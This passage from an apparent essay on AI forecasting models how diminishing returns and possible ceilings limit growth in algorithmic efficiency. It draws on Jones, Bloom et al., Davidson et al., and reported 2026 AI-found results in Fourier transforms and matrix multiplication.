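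That condition is hard to meet when each recipe is a way of training a model and researchers must run an experiment to learn its value. Twenty optional techniques allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. If compute for experiments grows 5x a year and each test uses the same amount of compute, researchers who can test every combination of twenty techniques will need 8.6 years before they can test every combination of forty. They could add only about 2.3 techniques a year, which is linear growth instead of the exponential growth in N that Jones's mechanism requires. His mechanism can sustain exponential progress in AI only if researchers can judge most combinations without running them.

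Kortum's model also predicts that the number of valuable new ideas stays constant from year to year, with each bringing a proportional improvement, whereas in Jones's the improvements are small and their number has to rise exponentially. Jones finds that the annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favors his model. This evidence is indirect, since it covers the whole economy and a patent need not be a record-breaking idea. In a Yale job-market paper, Teng asks whether recombination sustains growth or crowds out fundamentally new ideas.

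### Eighteen times the researchers

Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, is a well-known example of progress that takes more and more research effort to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They find that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means chips kept improving because the industry hired more researchers as the productivity of each one fell.

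The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year. Over the two years it takes chip density to double, productivity falls by 13%, so the next doubling takes about 15% more researchers. This corresponds to a β of about 0.2 in the research equation. With a β of about 1 for algorithms, each doubling in efficiency would take twice as much research as the one before. If both figures are right, each doubling has increased the research needed for the next one much more for algorithms than for chips. Algorithms have still improved faster because the resources for AI research have grown far faster than the number of chip researchers.

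### If research stops growing

Suppose research effort R stays constant. Algorithmic efficiency S then follows

S' = R × S^(1 − β)

With S starting at 1 and β above zero, the solution is

S = (1 + βRt)^(1/β)

This has no ceiling, and S passes any level eventually. But its growth rate is R/(1 + βRt), which falls every year, so growth is slower than exponential. If β is 1, S rises by the same amount each year, in a straight line. The table starts from growth of 3x a year, which makes R equal to ln 3, or 1.1:

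| β | Years for the first OOM | Years for the second | Years for four | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 24 | 334x |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 45 | 129x |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 180 | 42x |
| 1 | 8.2 | 82 | 9,100 | 12x |

At a steady 3x a year, algorithmic efficiency would rise by an order of magnitude every 2.1 years and by 59,000x in ten years. If research stays constant, each order of magnitude takes 10^β times as long as the one before. Kwa's model for METR samples β from between 0.3 and 1. Within that range, four orders of magnitude could take anywhere from 45 years to longer than recorded history.

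If research effort R stays constant, the growth rate eventually approaches 1/(βt), whatever the value of R. A larger R therefore raises efficiency permanently but speeds up its growth only temporarily. To keep efficiency growing 3x a year, research has to grow by a factor of 3^β a year. Over ten years that is a 27-fold increase if β is 0.3 and a 59,000-fold increase if β is 1. The number of human researchers could perhaps grow 27-fold in a decade, but a 59,000-fold increase would have to come from compute and AI labor.

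### What a ceiling does to a forecast

Suppose instead that research keeps growing fast enough, but only four orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement remain. At 3x a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, they last 8.4 years. With Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, closing a gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes 5.7 years, so the ceiling doesn't change that forecast. Closing a gap of 12 takes 11.4 years without the ceiling and 13.9 years with it, because algorithms can supply only four of the twelve orders of magnitude, and hardware and spending have to supply the other eight at a combined 0.57 a year.

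In general, if A is the remaining algorithmic room and h the growth rate of physical compute, both in orders of magnitude, the wait is

T = the larger of D/g and (D − A)/h

| Room for algorithms (OOM) | Used up after (years) | Wait for a gap of 6 (years) | Wait for a gap of 12 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

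The ceiling on algorithmic efficiency affects the shorter forecast only if fewer than 2.7 orders of magnitude of improvement remain, and the longer one only if fewer than 5.4 remain.

This calculation assumes that algorithms improve at an undiminished rate until they hit the ceiling, which is unlikely. If the rate instead falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude left, a ceiling four orders of magnitude away gives waits of 6.6 and 15.1 years. The shorter forecast then lengthens by almost a year, even though developers never reach the ceiling.

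The delay also depends on the other drivers. If spending stopped growing when algorithmic efficiency reached its limit, only hardware would keep improving, at 1.5x a year. The last 3.2 orders of magnitude of the longer forecast would then take 18 years, for a total wait of more than 26 years.

### How much room is left?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the most explicit estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note they describe as rough. They estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17.

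They start by estimating that a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. (Cotra's lifetime anchor is higher because she allowed for machines learning less efficiently than brains.) They then extend the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assume that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of its computations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.

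The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude would come from doing better than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and Davidson and colleagues consider the brain severely undertrained for its size. The brain also has to meet biological constraints that computers don't, and evolution found its design by blind search. Large differences between individuals suggest that better designs are possible.

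The first part of the estimate has more support than the second, because the brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible. But the figure of 5 depends on the assumed size of GPT-6 and on treating a FLOP in a chip as equivalent to a FLOP in a brain. The second part, the other 4 to 12, is a judgment about systems that nobody has built.

Even the low end of the range, nine orders of magnitude, would keep most forecasts below the ceiling. Nine orders would last 19 years at 3x a year, or nine years at 10x, and algorithms contribute only 5.4 orders to a 12-order forecast at 3x. Cotra's limits were much tighter, at one to five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues add that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches a physical limit, and the table for constant research shows how severe this slowdown could be.

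Human learning also provides a consistency check. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the requirement is 12 orders of magnitude higher, it is 5 × 10^38 FLOP with today's algorithms, almost 15 orders of magnitude more than a brain uses in a lifetime. If algorithms could improve by only four orders of magnitude, the best possible algorithm would still need more than ten billion times as much computation as a person. A forecaster who assumes both a requirement this large and a limit this low has to explain why machines can never come close to the brain's efficiency.

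One explanation is that the figure of 10^24 FLOP leaves out the head start that evolution gives every brain. This head start greatly affects how much compute it takes to find a brain-like algorithm, but has less effect on how much it takes to run one once it is found. Another explanation is that the brain does far more computation than the estimate assumes. Without such a reason, a simulation should sample the compute requirement and the room for algorithmic improvement jointly, so that a larger requirement implies more room.

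### The Fourier transform

Guesses about the limits of algorithms can be wrong even for small, exactly defined problems. The discrete Fourier transform calculates the frequencies in a signal from N samples. Doing this directly takes about N² operations. In 1965 Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N. For a million samples, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer operations.

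For the next six decades, nobody improved on N log N by more than a constant factor, and many people came to believe that it was the limit. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that takes about N × (log N)^(1 − ε) operations. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10^−13. For a million samples, that would save about three operations in every ten trillion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the algorithm. Cook said it had no practical value for now but wondered whether the improvement would grow.

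It grew within seven weeks. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that on November 24 OpenAI proved that the true minimum is about N times the square root of log N. The proof gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this number and shows that no algorithm of the same kind can do better.

Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof concerns linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The proof counts these steps. With a million samples, replacing log N (about 20) with its square root (about 4.5) would cut the FFT's step count by a factor of at most four or five, ignoring constant factors. Real programs may gain nothing, because the step count excludes the time needed to move data, and the weights can be so large that rounding errors could spoil the result.

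Earlier proofs that N log N was necessary relied on restrictions. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, assumed that no weight in the circuit was larger than one. The new algorithm is possible because the circuit may use any weights. A proven limit applies only under the assumptions of its proof, and engineers can sometimes change those assumptions.

The belief about integer multiplication failed in the same way. OpenAI's October release also contained a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) notes that n log n "was widely believed to be optimal", and that most of the other surprising results in the release had at least been expected to be true.

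Six decades without a record were equally consistent with a search near its ceiling and one in which the next good idea was very hard for people to find. AI then made the search easier. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about treating a long pause in algorithmic progress as evidence of a limit, especially if it came before AI could join the search. But mathematics is unusually suited to automated search because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method takes an expensive experiment.

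### Why training has no proven floor

Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, and theorists now know a limit on how efficient that can become, too. The ordinary method takes about n^3 operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. OpenAI's November release includes a proof that the exponent cannot be lower than 9/4, which an algorithm from October achieves. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that the result disproves a long-standing conjecture that matrix multiplication could take barely longer than writing down the entries.

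For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 would reduce the number of operations by a factor of 1,000 if constant factors did not matter, but they can cancel such reductions at any practical size. The floor applies only to a single multiplication of a given size, so a better training method could still reduce total computation by using smaller matrices, skipping most of the multiplications or learning more from each example.

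Establishing a minimum amount of computation for training as a whole would require an exact definition of the problem. The Fourier transform has such a definition, since its input is any list of N numbers and a formula gives the correct output. Training is harder to define because its goal is a level of performance on tasks that researchers can only sample. Developers can also choose the data, and better data can reduce the computation needed without any change to the learning algorithm.

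The minimum compute needed to produce a trained model also depends on what the developer knows beforehand. The program that produces a given model with the least computation contains the model's parameters and copies them out, which is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the model. The minimum is therefore meaningful only for a specified level of starting knowledge, including published methods, curated data and the output of earlier models. Researchers who measure distillation face the same choice when they decide whether to count the teacher's compute.

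The limit may also depend on scale. If the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, a future design's advantage could too. The remaining room for improvement would then vary with the amount of compute, so it could not be given as a single number of orders of magnitude.

Hardware efficiency is easier to bound than algorithmic efficiency. Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's principle, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Assuming ten erasures per FLOP, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, though only about two are possible with present chip technology. In principle, reversible computing could exceed this limit because it avoids erasing information. Users of *GATE* can set a maximum for hardware efficiency, but a modeler who adds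 one for algorithms has no similar physical law to base it on.

### Exponential or S-curve?

Growth that approaches a ceiling often follows an S-curve, like the logistic curves in Cotra's model. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to make even very fast AI progress level off this way eventually, but say that nobody knows when those frictions will begin to matter for AI-driven research.

Past data can't settle this, because the early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential. In a logistic curve, the growth rate is

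growth rate = r × (1 − S/ceiling)

where r is the initial rate. If the ceiling is 10,000 times today's efficiency, growth today is only 0.01% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. Starting from 3x a year, growth would proceed as follows:

| Years from now | Share of the ceiling reached | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 3.00x |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.97x |
| 6 | 7% | 2.8x |
| 8 | 40% | 1.9x |
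| 10 | 86% | 1.2x |

Growth would stay within the defensible range of 2x to 10x a year until about the eighth year, when efficiency could rise only another 2.5-fold. The warning would come sooner if growth slowed with each order of magnitude used up, as in the gradual case above. Growth would then fall from 3x to 2.3x a year after the first of four orders of magnitude, but even that drop is smaller than the disagreement between today's studies.

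A trend can also consist of several S-curves. Each new method brings large gains at first and smaller ones later, and the total keeps growing as long as another method arrives in time. The Transformer and reasoning models may both be examples of such methods. Smooth past growth shows that new methods have arrived in time so far, but it is little help in judging whether another one exists.

Tracking research effort as well as efficiency could be more informative. With a power-law tail, each successive doubling of efficiency needs 2^β times as much research as the last. Near a ceiling, that factor begins to rise, and it may do so before the efficiency trend visibly slows, because research budgets are growing. To detect the change, researchers would need several years of figures from the same company on experimental compute, staff and algorithmic progress. Anthropic redacted the figures on algorithmic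 progress from METR's assessment.
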